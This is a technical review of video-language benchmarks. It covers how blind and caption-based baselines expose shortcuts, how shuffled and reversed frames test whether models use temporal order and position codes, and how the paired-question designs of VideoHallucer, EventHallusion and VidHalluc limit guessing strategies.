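| Frame | one frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
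| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or one continuous tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | | 38 |

The figure of 15 follows by subtraction from the others. Altogether, 35 benchmarks break before an attacker sees any frame.

Most of the attackers are current models. Claude Opus 5 reads the options alone, and both it and Gemini 3.5 Flash read the questions without the video. At the pool level, one attacker copies the answer from a nearly identical earlier question, another gives a language model the eight most similar questions with their answers, and a simple classifier learns to predict the answer letter from the wording. Near-duplicates make up at least half of the questions in 63 benchmarks, and these attackers can try to exploit them. Repetition isn't necessarily a flaw, since TVBench reuses its templates on purpose, and repeated wording helps an attacker only if the correct answers repeat too.

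The exploitability of a benchmark B at level ℓ is the best margin over chance that any attacker reaches:

$$\varepsilon_\ell(B) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_\ell} \mathrm{acc}_B(a) - c$$

Here 𝒜_ℓ is the set of attackers up to that level, acc_B(a) is the accuracy of attacker a, and c is chance. The benchmark breaks at the first level where

$$\varepsilon_\ell(B) \geq s^* - c - \delta$$

The reference accuracy s* is Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with 32 ordered frames. Song and colleagues use 128 frames instead for some long-video benchmarks, where the 32-frame score is close to chance. The tolerance δ is 5 points, about the sampling error for 300 questions.

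If the reference model scores 62% on a four-option benchmark and the best attacker without any frames scores 48%, the benchmark passes the first three levels. If Claude then scores 58% from captions, the exploitability at the frame level is 58 − 25 = 33 points. The benchmark breaks at that level because 33 exceeds the threshold of 62 − 25 − 5 = 32.

Chance appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, so an attacker breaks the benchmark if it comes within 5 points of the reference model. If the reference model scores 29% where chance is 25%, an attacker that always picks the same position will break the benchmark at the option level. Such a benchmark may have no shortcut and simply be too hard for the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that option-level breaks are especially common where the reference accuracy is near chance.

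The attackers can also be better reasoners than the reference model. On four of the 98 benchmarks that passed the option level, a blind attacker outscored Gemini, which had the video. Claude, using captions, outscored it on nine. Some of those results may reflect the difference between Claude and Gemini more than any weakness in the questions. Comparing each model with itself, as an order gain does, avoids this problem.

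### One frame or thirty-two captions

On the 78 benchmarks where Song and colleagues could compare all the inputs, a single frame came within 5 points of the reference on only 8, and its median improvement over the blind attacker was just 3.3 points. Captions came within 5 points of the reference on 23. The 27 breaks at the frame level therefore do not mean that a model can pass 27 benchmarks with a single frame.

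A captioning model wrote each caption from one frame, without seeing the question. But Claude then read the captions of 32 frames spanning the whole clip. In the kitchen example, one caption might mention a raised blue lid and a later one a raised red lid, so a reader given the captions in order could work out which pot the man opened first. A caption break can therefore mean that text is an adequate substitute for pixels, even on a question that depends on order. It shows a static shortcut only if one caption is enough, or if the captions work just as well when shuffled.

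### What survives shuffling

Song and colleagues ran both order-level tests on 51 benchmarks. A model kept a median of 96% of its full-video accuracy with shuffled frames and 78% with a continuous tenth of the video. On a four-option test, subtracting chance would lower the 96% to 93% for a model that scores 60% and to 86% for one that scores 35%, so shuffling usually has little effect on accuracy by either measure.

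The 96% median is hard to reconcile with the number of breaks. If Gemini keeps 96% of its score after shuffling, it loses at most 4 points, and the benchmark should break. This should happen on about half or more of the 51 benchmarks, yet only 15 first break at the order level. Either the 51 include benchmarks that had already broken at a lower level, or the median partly reflects the other model tested, Qwen3-VL-8B. A weaker model can lose almost nothing from shuffling and still score far below the reference. In both cases, the 96% does not directly measure how many benchmarks fail the order test.

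Benchmarks that focus on time do better than the rest. Song and colleagues classify 18 of the 115 benchmarks as temporal, based on what most of their questions require. Ten of these pass every level, compared with 28 of the other 97. Six of the temporal benchmarks fail on the answer options alone, perhaps because the wording leaks the answer or because the reference scores are very low.

They also looked at 15 benchmarks whose designers claim to test temporal reasoning. On six of the 15, models retain over 90% of their accuracy when the frames are shuffled. But seven reach the order level, and on six of those seven, shuffling removes at least a quarter of the accuracy. So current models do depend on frame order on some benchmarks, and screening out the easier shortcuts first can identify them.

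Song and colleagues report that 30 of the 89 benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 (34%) break before any visual input, compared with 5 of the 26 released through 2024 (19%). The rise comes from the text and pool levels, which account for 17 breaks among the newer benchmarks and one among the older ones. The researchers suggest that language models, which now write or refine many of the questions, leave the answer recoverable from the text. MVBench's impossible options came about this way. The explanation is plausible, but the trend rests on so few older benchmarks that four more early breaks among them would have closed the gap.

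### Counting questions and counting benchmarks

Video-Oasis counts questions and Video-Index mainly counts benchmarks, and neither figure can be converted into the other. If an attacker can answer 54 of 100 four-option questions without the video and guesses on the other 46, it gets about 11 or 12 of those right and scores roughly 65%. If the reference model scores 80%, the benchmark doesn't break, although more than half of its questions have a shortcut. Another benchmark may break with far fewer such questions if the reference model scores poorly on it.

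A model's overall accuracy on a benchmark is also steadier than the label that marks any one question as solvable or not. When Song and colleagues put the same answer options in eight different orders, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy varied by a median of 5 points, but its chosen answer changed on a median of 37% of the questions. Many of these changes must have cancelled out in the overall accuracy, but they would still affect a list of which questions the model can solve.

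The results depend heavily on how an audit combines several attempts. VBenchComp and Video-Oasis require models to agree before they call something a shortcut, which keeps out lucky guesses. The main Video-Index audit takes the best single attacker for a whole benchmark, which slightly favours attackers. Counting a question as solved whenever any attempt succeeds favours them much more.

Song and colleagues use a rule of that last kind to build their own test set, also called Video-Index. They discard a question if Qwen3-VL-8B answers it from the text, from the options alone or from one frame, or if the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B answers it from 32 frames, either in order or shuffled. This removes 76% of the distinct questions. That figure doesn't measure how common shortcuts are, so it isn't comparable to the 54% of Video-Oasis. One of the five attempts uses the ordered frames, so it removes questions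 that a small model may have answered by following events properly. Lucky guesses can also remove questions. If each attempt were an independent random guess among four options, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, of the questions. The match with the actual figure is a coincidence, because the attempts are not independent and the models do better than guess. Removing too many questions does little harm when the aim is to collect 840 hard ones from a very large pool.

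The same difficulty affects another experiment by Lim and colleagues. They counted a question as solved if either the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B or the version that reasons step by step got it right. The two versions scored 33.8% and 34.6% separately and 46.2% combined, which is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. They take this as a sign of how much a model could gain by choosing when to reason, but two independent random guessers would reach about 45% under the same rule.

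### Solvable by a shortcut and solved by a shortcut

All three audits establish, with varying reliability, that some system can answer a question from reduced input, but not that a model given the full video answered it that way. A model can answer "Does the scene take place on a beach?" from one frame or after processing every frame and following the whole sequence, and the correct answer is the same either way.

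The share of questions with a shortcut doesn't show how much of a model's score comes from shortcuts. If a model scores 60% on a benchmark in which 54% of the questions have a shortcut, its correct answers could include all 54 shortcut questions in every 100, or as few as 14. Knowing which questions it got right narrows down how much of its score came from shortcuts but doesn't settle it. In the experiment where Lim and colleagues pointed out the relevant part of the video, about 80% of Eagle2.5's correct answers with normal input were to questions labeled as shortcuts. Eagle2.5 also got 22% of the labeled questions wrong, so it couldn't always use a shortcut that worked for the testing models.

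Song and colleagues also caution that a score above the best attack rules out only the shortcuts they tested. Surviving every level doesn't show that a benchmark measures temporal grounding. A stronger attacker may later break it, and a benchmark can survive because its questions need fine detail or many separate views.

To judge a benchmark, it is enough to know that its questions can be solved without the video, whether or not a model solved them that way. If an attacker without the video can come close to a model's score, that score is poor evidence that the model followed the events, and equally poor evidence that it can't follow them. Tuning that improves a model's score on such a benchmark may have taught it something about time, but the benchmark can't show this.

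Testing whether a model used a shortcut requires cases where the shortcut and the video lead to different answers. Ahn and colleagues created such cases by rearranging instructional videos. GPT-4o tended to repeat its original answer, which is direct evidence that it relied on something other than the order it was shown. Counting the questions solvable by a shortcut could not have provided this evidence.

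## TempCompass with reversed frames: what shuffling does not show

Before Ahn and colleagues rearranged their instructional videos, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built the *TempCompass* benchmark around pairs of clips in which a shortcut that works for one fails for the other. It has 410 clips, with questions about actions, speed, direction of movement, the order of events, and changes in an attribute such as colour or size. For every question type except actions, some clips have a partner that shows the same things but has a different correct answer. For direction and attribute change, the partner is the same clip played backwards. For event order, Liu and colleagues joined two clips in both possible orders. For speed, they put a clip above or below a faster or slower copy of itself.

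In one pair, the original clip shows a person picking up a pineapple, and the reversed clip shows the person putting it down. All three models in this example answered correctly for the original and wrongly for the reversed clip. The partner clips make static cues less useful but don't remove them. SPHINX-v2, a model for still images, scored 52.8% on multiple-choice questions about the unaltered clips (excluding actions) and 40.3% once the partner clips were included, with chance at about 30%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts remain.

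### Gains by question type

Rahman tested three Molmo2 models and two Qwen3-VL models on the 1,580 multiple-choice questions. The table gives each family's average gains in percentage points.

| Question type | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order gain, Molmo2 | Order gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute change | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Event order | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
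| Direction | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All questions | 22 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

Accuracy on attribute change and event order depends heavily on the order of the frames. The gains for direction are smaller, partly because the models do poorly on these questions even when the frames are in order. The Qwen3-VL models scored only 50% and 53%, compared with 28% for chance.

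The order gain for speed is probably so small because a fast object appears in widely spaced positions, and shuffling the frames doesn't bring those positions closer together. Order would matter for a question about whether the object speeds up or slows down, because reversing a clip of one gives a clip of the other. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry to make training clips with questions that a model cannot answer from the unordered frames.

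The models answer about 90% of action questions correctly with one frame and about half with blank frames, against 29% by chance. Action is the only question type for which Liu and colleagues made no partner clips, which probably explains much of the difference from the other types.

### Two sources of order

Apart from any written timestamps, a model can get the order of the frames from the sequence in which they arrive and from position codes, the position number or numbers that each token carries. The arrival sequence matters in Qwen3-VL because it uses causal attention, so tokens in a later frame can draw on those in an earlier one, but not the other way round. Molmo2 lets the visual tokens of all frames draw on one another in both directions, so it depends on the position codes to tell one order of frames from another.

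In the standard shuffled-frame test, the frames change places and receive the codes of their new places, so both sources change together. Rahman also changed them separately, with these results on TempCompass:

| Input | Molmo2-4B | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames and codes in order | 72.8% | 73.7% | 71.0% | 74.3% |
| Frames shuffled | 54.5% | 56.1% | 56.6% | 57.9% |
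| Only the codes shuffled | 55.3% | 58.0% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Frames shuffled, each with its original code | 71.5% | 71.6% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

The order gain is between 14 and 18 points for all four models, but the families differ widely in the last two rows. Molmo2 loses almost as much from shuffled codes as from shuffled frames, and it recovers nearly all of the loss when each shuffled frame gets its original code back. Qwen3-VL loses about 4 points from shuffled codes, and restoring the codes recovers only about 30% of the loss from shuffled frames.

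### The reversal conflict

A reversed clip often shows a coherent event with its own correct answer, which a shuffled clip usually does not. Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) tested reversal in *Causality Matters*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass. When they reversed only the position codes, the probability of the correct answer fell by between 1 and 2 points. When they reversed the frames and let each keep its original code, it fell by 15 points on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the model picks up temporal order mainly through causal attention. But they scored these tests only against the original answer, and its probability would fall whether the model followed the backward event or was confused by the input.

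Rahman uses the same reversal but also scores the answer that would be correct for the backward event. In one example, the background of a clip changes from pink to blue. With the clip simplified to four frames, the inputs look like this:

| Input | First frame | Second frame | Third frame | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clip | pink, code 1 | pinkish purple, code 2 | bluish purple, code 3 | blue, code 4 |
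| Plain reversal | blue, code 1 | bluish purple, code 2 | pinkish purple, code 3 | pink, code 4 |
| Reversal conflict | blue, code 4 | bluish purple, code 3 | pinkish purple, code 2 | pink, code 1 |

The test then works as follows:

1. The model answers the question for the original clip, where the correct answer is "from pink to blue".
2. It answers again for the plain reversal, an ordinary backward video in which the background goes from blue to pink. This shows whether it can follow the reversed event at all.
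3. It answers for the conflict, in which the frames run from blue to pink but their codes still describe a change from pink to blue.
4. Rahman scores the answers to the reversed inputs against both the forward and the reversed event.

In the conflict, Qwen3-VL answers "from blue to pink", following the frames, and Molmo2 answers "from pink to blue", following the codes.

The clearest results come from two tasks in TVBench, which Cores and colleagues rebuilt to resist static cues. In one, the model must identify which way an object moves (four options). In the other, it must identify which of two scenes came first (two options).

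| Task and model | Plain reversal, reversed answer | Conflict, reversed answer | Conflict, forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.9% | 60.8% | 5.6% |
| Movement, Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 65.1% | 4.7% |
| Movement, Molmo2-4B | 64.7% | 5.2% | 62.1% |
| Movement, Molmo2-8B | 60.3% | 7.8% | 67.2% |
| Scenes, Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.7% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| Scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.2% | 68.5% | 31.5% |
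| Scenes, Molmo2-4B | 78.3% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Scenes, Molmo2-8B | 78.3% | 14.7% | 85.3% |

The plain reversal and the conflict differ only in their position codes, and changing these codes is enough to switch most of Molmo2's answers to the reverse of the event shown in the frames. Qwen3-VL's answers mostly follow the frames, though its drop of about 9 points on the scene questions suggests that the codes have some influence on it too.

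Qwen3-VL's result on a third TVBench task, about what a person did first or last, is uninformative. The model gave the reversed answer for only 55% to 57% of the plain reversals, when guessing between the two options would give 50%, so it could barely follow those clips.

On TempCompass, the 4B and 8B models from both families score between 71% and 74%, and they gain about 20 points when given the full video instead of one frame. On TVBench, however, Molmo2 scores about 9 points higher than the other family.

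### Questions that one frame can answer

The result of the conflict is less clear for Qwen3-VL on TempCompass itself. Rahman scored the models on 141 attribute-change questions whose answer changes when the clip runs backwards. Molmo2-4B and Molmo2-8B chose the forward answer 97% of the time. The Qwen3-VL models also chose it more often than the reversed one, 58% to 35% for the 4B model and 55% to 41% for the 8B model. Taken alone, these figures would suggest Qwen3-VL also leans towards the codes.

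Rahman's explanation is that many of these questions have static cues. A model that answers from one frame will give the same answer whether the clip runs forward or backward, and the scoring counts this as a forward answer. *Before It Fades* (2026) describes a similar case where Qwen2.5-VL-7B can tell how an object-hiding game ended from the last frame alone, so reversing the frames barely changes its response.

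To reduce this problem, Rahman kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly from the full video and wrongly from one frame. On these, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the reversed answer 24 points more often (95% confidence interval 1 to 45), and the 4B model chose it 1 point more often (−21 to 23). Selecting questions by a model's own results can bias the comparison, so Rahman also tested Qwen3-VL on the questions selected using Molmo2's results. There, the 8B model chose the reversed answer 32 points more often and the 4B model 6 points more often, and again only the 8B model's difference was clearly above zero. TempCompass therefore gives strong evidence that Molmo2 follows the codes, but the evidence that Qwen3-VL follows the frames comes mainly from TVBench.

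The opposite conflict, with the frames running forwards and the codes backwards, supports the same division. The Qwen3-VL models gave the forward answer to 87% and 90% of the attribute-change questions, while the three Molmo2 models gave it to between 31% and 46%.

### The bias towards forward events

A model might also give forward answers because events normally run that way. To measure this bias, Rahman presented 95 of the reversed TempCompass clips as ordinary videos, with matching position codes. The Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL models had scored between 78% and 80% on the originals, but scored between 47% and 57% on the reversed clips. The forward answer made up between 68% and 75% of their errors, compared with about 37% if the errors were random. For example, when a time-lapse of a building's construction was reversed to show the building coming down, the models said that it was being constructed.

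Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, found the same tendency in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which described something as igniting whether the clip ran forwards or backwards. Yet the model seems to have some information about direction. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from its internal vectors whether a clip was reversed. The classifiers were right 73% of the time at the vision encoder and about 67% in the early layers of the language model, but only 51% to 53% in the late layers, close to the 50% expected by chance. The paper concludes that the language model overrides the signal, though the late layers might instead hold it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

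Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL have this bias to a similar degree, so it can't explain the difference between them. It leads to forward answers on only about 30% of the ordinary reversed clips, compared with 97% for Molmo2 in the conflict.

Reversal can also make a question easier. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38% on the forward movement clips in TVBench and 79% on the same clips reversed. Rahman traces this to the model's reliance on late frames. In many of the clips, objects enter quickly and then slow down, so reversal shifts most of the movement from the start to the end. Evaluations should therefore compare a model's accuracy on reversed clips with its accuracy in the conflict, as Rahman does, and not just with its accuracy on the originals.

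### What an order gain leaves open

The order gain shows that input order affects the score, but not whether the model took the order from the sequence of images or from the position codes. Sadhu and Cooper call the same difference a net advantage, since it also subtracts the questions that a model gets right only after shuffling.

Using the codes is not a shortcut in the way that guessing from the wording is, because the codes are normally correct and Molmo2 still has to recognize that one frame is pink and another blue. But if software attached the wrong codes to frames in the right order, Molmo2 would probably misreport the order of events, while Qwen3-VL would often get it right. If the frames arrived out of order but kept the right codes, Molmo2 would do better than Qwen3-VL.

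The reversal conflict requires access to a model's position codes, so researchers outside the companies can run it only on open models. Rahman's models come from three families and all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The third family, PerceptionLM, uses causal attention like Qwen3-VL and a simple one-number position code like Molmo2. Its results on the attribute-change questions fall between those of the other two, so neither design choice explains the difference alone. Shi and colleagues' causal-attention account doesn't fit Molmo2, but Molmo2 is also the only family compared whose visual tokens attend to one another in both directions.

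Reversed answers were available for only two question types in TempCompass and three tasks in TVBench. Qwen3-VL answered only 33% and 44% of the TempCompass direction questions correctly on ordinary reversed clips, so its results on those questions show little about the model. Both benchmarks use short videos, and Xue and colleagues rank them among the three most direction-sensitive of the eight they examined. The conflict is also artificial, so its percentages do not estimate how often a model gets events in the wrong order in normal use.

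### Disruption as an explanation

A shuffled clip jumps around in ways that ordinary training videos do not, although some training methods now include shuffled clips. Part of the performance drop after shuffling may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of frame order.

The unnatural order of shuffled frames doesn't always lower accuracy. On TempCompass, shuffling lowers Qwen3-VL's accuracy by about one point on action and speed questions. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling slightly raised Qwen3-VL's score on a set of clips of facial expressions, from 0.551 to 0.554. The paper calls this definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. But shuffling lowers the same model family's accuracy by 37 points on TempCompass's attribute change questions, so it is more likely that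 the model doesn't need frame order to name an emotion.

*Moment-Video* (2026) found a similar contrast between question types. For one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, shuffling barely changed accuracy on questions about whether a brief event is visible (28.9% before and 29.6% after), but it cut accuracy on counting questions from 21.4% to 11.0%. Counting requires the model to tell one long event from several short ones, which is hard when the frames of each event are scattered.

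Rahman also ruled out disruption from mismatched frame pairs. Qwen3-VL's vision encoder processes frames in pairs, so shuffling the frames before encoding can combine two unrelated moments. Shuffling the encoder's output instead, which keeps the original pairs intact, changed accuracy by less than one point.

None of this rules out disruption on harder questions, since a question answerable from one frame may stay answerable under almost any rearrangement of the others. Reversing the frames gives better evidence on those harder questions. On attribute-change questions, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the original answer 83% of the time with the frames in order, 43% with them shuffled and 16% with them reversed. On event-order questions, the figures were 81%, 49% and 17%. Chance is about 29% for attribute change and 32% for event order. A model that was only confused should score near chance, so the much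 lower scores on reversed clips indicate that it was following the new order to a different answer.

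## VideoHallucer, EventHallusion and VidHalluc: what their questions require

Rahman ran the reversal tests on benchmarks of general video understanding. To show that a model hallucinates less, developers often report scores on hallucination benchmarks such as VideoHallucer, EventHallusion and VidHalluc, all from 2024. Most of the questions in these benchmarks concern things a model could see in one or a few frames, and only a small share depend on the order of events. The designers had good reasons for this, but it limits what a higher score can show.

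### Two questions about one clip

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoHallucer*, wrote yes-or-no questions in pairs. A basic question asks about something the clip shows, and a hallucinated question asks about something it doesn't show. Wang and colleagues score the answers by paired accuracy, so that a model can't raise its score by rejecting false claims if it also starts rejecting true ones. By design, the benchmark has 200 pairs in each of five categories:

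- *Object-relation.* Annotators took clips averaging 7 seconds and replaced an object, or the relation between two objects, with something that looks similar.
- *Temporal.* In 50 pairs, the model has to say whether an event comes at the beginning or the end of a clip. Another 75 pairs concern which of two events came first, and the other 75 concern which lasted longer.
- *Semantic detail.* Annotators compared two similar-looking segments of longer videos and asked about a difference between them, such as a number of objects or some written text. This category has as many clips as questions, so the two questions in a pair probably go with different segments.
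- *Extrinsic factual.* Most of these clips are instructional videos, about three minutes long on average. Annotators cut out the final steps and asked whether, based on the video, one should carry out one of them.
- *Extrinsic non-factual.* These pairs use the same clips and basic questions, but annotators changed the hallucinated question to contradict common knowledge.

The two extrinsic categories share their basic questions, so there are 1,800 different questions about 948 clips. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) used 976 pairs in its evaluation instead of the planned 1,000.

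The *VideoHallucer* data files contain many of the extrinsic factual question pairs. For a clip about pancakes, the basic question is whether to melt butter in a pan, and the hallucinated question is whether to pour maple syrup on top. The correct answer to the second is no, because the clip doesn't show that step. For a clip about spring rolls, the basic question is about stir-frying cabbage and carrot, and the hallucinated question is about frying the rolls in lard.

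A model that relies on its language prior will probably answer yes to the maple syrup question and fail the pair. The non-factual category is easier to pass without the video. If the hallucinated question were whether to boil the pancakes (an invented example), a model could answer both questions correctly from common knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that larger models and more training data helped with counterfactual questions but did little for the extrinsic factual ones. That fits this explanation, since a larger language model has learned more about cooking.

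The wording of even the factual questions may reveal their answers. Among about 100 of these pairs in the data files, at least ten hallucinated questions contain the word "serve", and none of the basic questions does. At least five mention lard, and the answer to all of those is no. A model probably wouldn't guess such a rule unaided, but it could learn the rule by training on similar questions. So could the attackers in Video-Index that see other questions from a benchmark with their answers.

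The table shows percentage scores for people and several models. The first four rows come from the *VideoHallucer* leaderboard and the last two from *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026). EVA is a system that chooses which parts of a video to inspect before it answers.

| | Basic questions | Hallucinated questions | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0 | 88.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 74.2 | 53.3 |
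| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 68.8 | 49.6 |
| EVA | 88.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |

Video-LLaVA scored higher than people on the basic questions, mainly because it answered yes to almost everything. EVA scored 14 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL on the basic questions but 10 points lower on the pairs. Paired accuracy does not reward a model for tending to say yes.

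A rise in paired accuracy can come from a change in a model's tendency to answer yes. Suppose a model assigns a higher probability to the true claim than to the false one in every pair, but answers yes to any claim it considers at least 30% likely. It may answer yes to both questions most of the time. If training raises the threshold to 50%, many of those pairs become correct, even though the model's perception of the videos has not changed.

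### Unusual events and misleading questions

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) designed *EventHallusion* so that a model's learned associations would lead it to wrong answers. They collected 400 internet clips, which average about 11 seconds according to *ARGUS* (2025), and blurred any captions that might reveal the answer. The benchmark has 711 questions in three groups.

Clips in the *Entire* group show an unusual event throughout, such as a sheep riding a skateboard. *Mix* clips combine ordinary and unusual events, as when a woman on a paddleboard falls into the water. For both groups, three annotators had to agree that the event was unusual. The *Misleading* group pairs ordinary clips with questions about a different ordinary event involving the same objects. In one clip, a person kneels beside a bicycle and works on its wheel, and the question is whether the person is riding it.

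In EventHallusion, the model answers 409 yes-or-no questions, and for the Entire and Mix clips it also describes the video. A program checks the first word of each yes-or-no answer, and GPT-4o judges whether each description matches the unusual event. Video-LLaVA described a skateboarding sheep as a goat carrying a skateboard under its legs, and GPT-4o marked that wrong.

EventHallusion doesn't score its questions in pairs. Every Misleading question names an event that doesn't happen, so a program that always answers no would get them all right. Most of the Entire questions do the same, although the correct answer to at least one is yes. GPT-4o's score of 100% on the Misleading group is therefore weak evidence by itself. Its 92.8% on the Mix group is more convincing, because the correct answer to some of those questions, such as whether anything unexpected happened, is yes. ShareGPT4Video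 got 6.9% on the Misleading group, which must come largely from saying yes. A developer could greatly improve such a model's score by making it less likely to answer yes.

Zhang and colleagues report that most models do worse on Mix clips than on Entire ones, and they suggest that the ordinary events distract the models. Nearly all the description results show this drop, but on the yes-or-no questions all eleven models did better on Mix clips. The different proportions of yes and no answers could explain some of this, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether mixed events are harder to follow.

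### One question about two clips

Li, Im and Fazli (2024) built *VidHalluc* around pairs of clips that CLIP or a similar image-text model rates as very similar but that DINOv2, a model trained only on images, rates as visually different. They expected video-language models to confuse such clips because most of these models use a CLIP-type vision encoder. The videos come from three existing collections of captioned clips. GPT-4 extracted the actions and scenes from the captions, and people then checked the clips and questions, correcting about 11% of the questions.

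Of VidHalluc's 9,295 questions, 8,250 are about actions in paired clips. In the yes-or-no version, the model must say whether a named action is the main one in a clip. It answers the same question for both clips in a pair, and the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. In the four-option version, one wrong option is the action from the other clip. GPT-4o wrote the other two wrong options after looking at a frame, so that they would suit the same scene. One set of options lists wakeboarding, changing gears, adjusting the rearview mirror and turning the steering wheel.

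GPT-4o scored 81.2% on VidHalluc's yes-or-no questions and 66.8% under a stricter rule that counts pairs of questions. The first figure seems already to require the right answer for both clips, because Video-ChatGPT scored only 9.5% by that measure, and a model that always said yes would get 50% if each answer counted separately. If so, random guessing earns 25% with either two options or four, and the models' better scores with four options may be less surprising than Li, Im and Fazli find them.

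Another 600 questions test the order of events. Li, Im and Fazli took two clips that follow each other in the original video, joined them in that order, and asked the model to put two named actions in order. In one example, the actions are cleaning the sinks and placing a bottle with blue liquid, and placing the bottle comes first. They also instructed the model to name just one action if it can detect only one.

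Guessing between the two orders at random would score about 50%. Seven of the eight open models scored below that, and PLLaVA scored 16.5%. Confusion about order can't explain scores this low. In nearly half of the wrong answers, the models had identified only one action, so scores depend heavily on whether a model recognises both actions.

Li, Im and Fazli also tested DINO-HEAL, their method that uses DINOv2 to find the most prominent parts of each frame and gives those parts more weight in the model's input. It adds no information about time, yet it raised VideoLLaMA2's score on the order questions from 26.2% to 44.5% and Video-ChatGPT's from 30.2% to 41.8%. Both models stayed below 50%, and the most likely explanation for the gains is that they detected more of the actions. A large gain on questions about order can therefore come from better recognition within single frames.

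The last 445 questions ask whether the scene changes and, if so, from what to what. Li, Im and Fazli joined pairs of clips from different scenes in both possible orders and added a similar number of videos without a change. The classification part of the score is

((MCC + 1) / 2)²

where MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 if a model's yes-or-no answers always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. A model that always says yes has an MCC of 0 and gets 25%. VILA and Video-LLaVA did exactly this. The description part compares the named scenes with the correct ones, and it counts for 40% of the total. VILA's descriptions were good enough to bring its total to 35.0%, higher than five of the other seven open models, though it never once reported that a scene stayed the same.

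### What each kind of pair rules out

Linking questions in pairs makes some guessing strategies useless but does not affect others. The table gives the paired accuracy each strategy can reach in principle on yes-or-no questions, derived from the design of the pairs rather than measured on a model.

| Strategy | Opposite questions, one clip | Same question, two clips that look different | Same question, same frames in two orders |
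|---|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flip a coin for each answer | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Judge plausibility from the wording | up to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use one random frame from each clip | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to 25% |
| Use shuffled frames | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to 25% |

VideoHallucer pairs questions that have opposite correct answers. A model that says yes with probability *p*, regardless of the question, gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest, at 25%, when *p* = 0.5, so a bias towards yes or no can't beat random guessing. But a model may still get both right by judging which claim is more plausible, or by using a single frame.

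The 25% figure also assumes that the two guesses are independent. Suppose one question asks whether the man opened the blue pot before the red one, and the other asks whether he opened the red pot before the blue one. A model that guesses the order without using the video, and answers both questions consistently with that guess, will get both right half the time. A score of 45% on such pairs would therefore not be evidence that the model used the video, even though it is well above 25%. A model could score even higher without the video by guessing the more plausible order of events.

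VidHalluc's yes-or-no action questions use the same wording for both clips in a pair. A model without the video therefore receives identical input both times, and any fixed rule produces the same answer, which is wrong for one of the clips. This blocks every language shortcut, including unnoticed patterns in the wording. A single frame can still be enough to answer correctly, because Li, Im and Fazli deliberately chose clips that look different.

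A single frame from a random position is useless only when the two clips contain the same frames and the correct answer depends on their order. The first frame can still reveal that order. A clip and its reversal nearly meet this condition, as do two scenes joined in both orders. VidHalluc's scene changes have this structure, but VidHalluc scores each video separately, so a model gets credit for one order even if it fails on the other. Its order questions lack this structure because they use only the original order.

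### How much evidence the questions need

The next table estimates the least evidence that is usually enough to answer each type of question. The estimates are based on the benchmarks' designs and sample items, not on measurements. The EventHallusion group sizes are inferred from the percentages in the paper's results and count only the yes-or-no questions.

| Benchmark and type | Size | Evidence that would usually suffice |
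|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer, object-relation | 200 pairs | one frame, or several if the relation involves movement |
| VideoHallucer, start or end | 50 pairs | frames with known positions |
| VideoHallucer, which came first | 75 pairs | ordered frames |
| VideoHallucer, which lasted longer | 75 pairs | several frames in any order |
| VideoHallucer, semantic detail | 200 pairs | one well-chosen frame |
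| VideoHallucer, extrinsic factual | 200 pairs | frames from the whole clip in any order |
| VideoHallucer, extrinsic non-factual | 200 pairs | often the wording alone |
| EventHallusion, Entire | 114 | one frame |
| EventHallusion, Mix | 193 | one well-timed frame, or several |
| EventHallusion, Misleading | 102 | one frame, or always saying no |
| VidHalluc, actions | 8,250 | one frame in most cases |
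| VidHalluc, order of actions | 600 | ordered frames, or the usual order of such actions |
| VidHalluc, scene changes | 445 | two frames to detect a change, ordered frames to describe it |

A model can tell which of two events lasted longer by counting the evenly spaced frames that show each one, and shuffling the frames doesn't change the count. An extrinsic factual question requires the model to establish that a step is missing, which it can't do from a single frame. A model that samples 8 frames from a three-minute clip gets one about every 23 seconds, and could easily overlook a step that the clip does show.

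The action questions are the hardest to classify. A frame of someone holding a steering wheel may not show whether they are turning it, and a frame of someone picking up a cup looks much like one of someone putting it down. *VidHalluc* includes actions with cups among its examples of what models confuse. A single frame probably leaves doubt in many of its 8,250 action questions, but the paper doesn't separate these from the rest.

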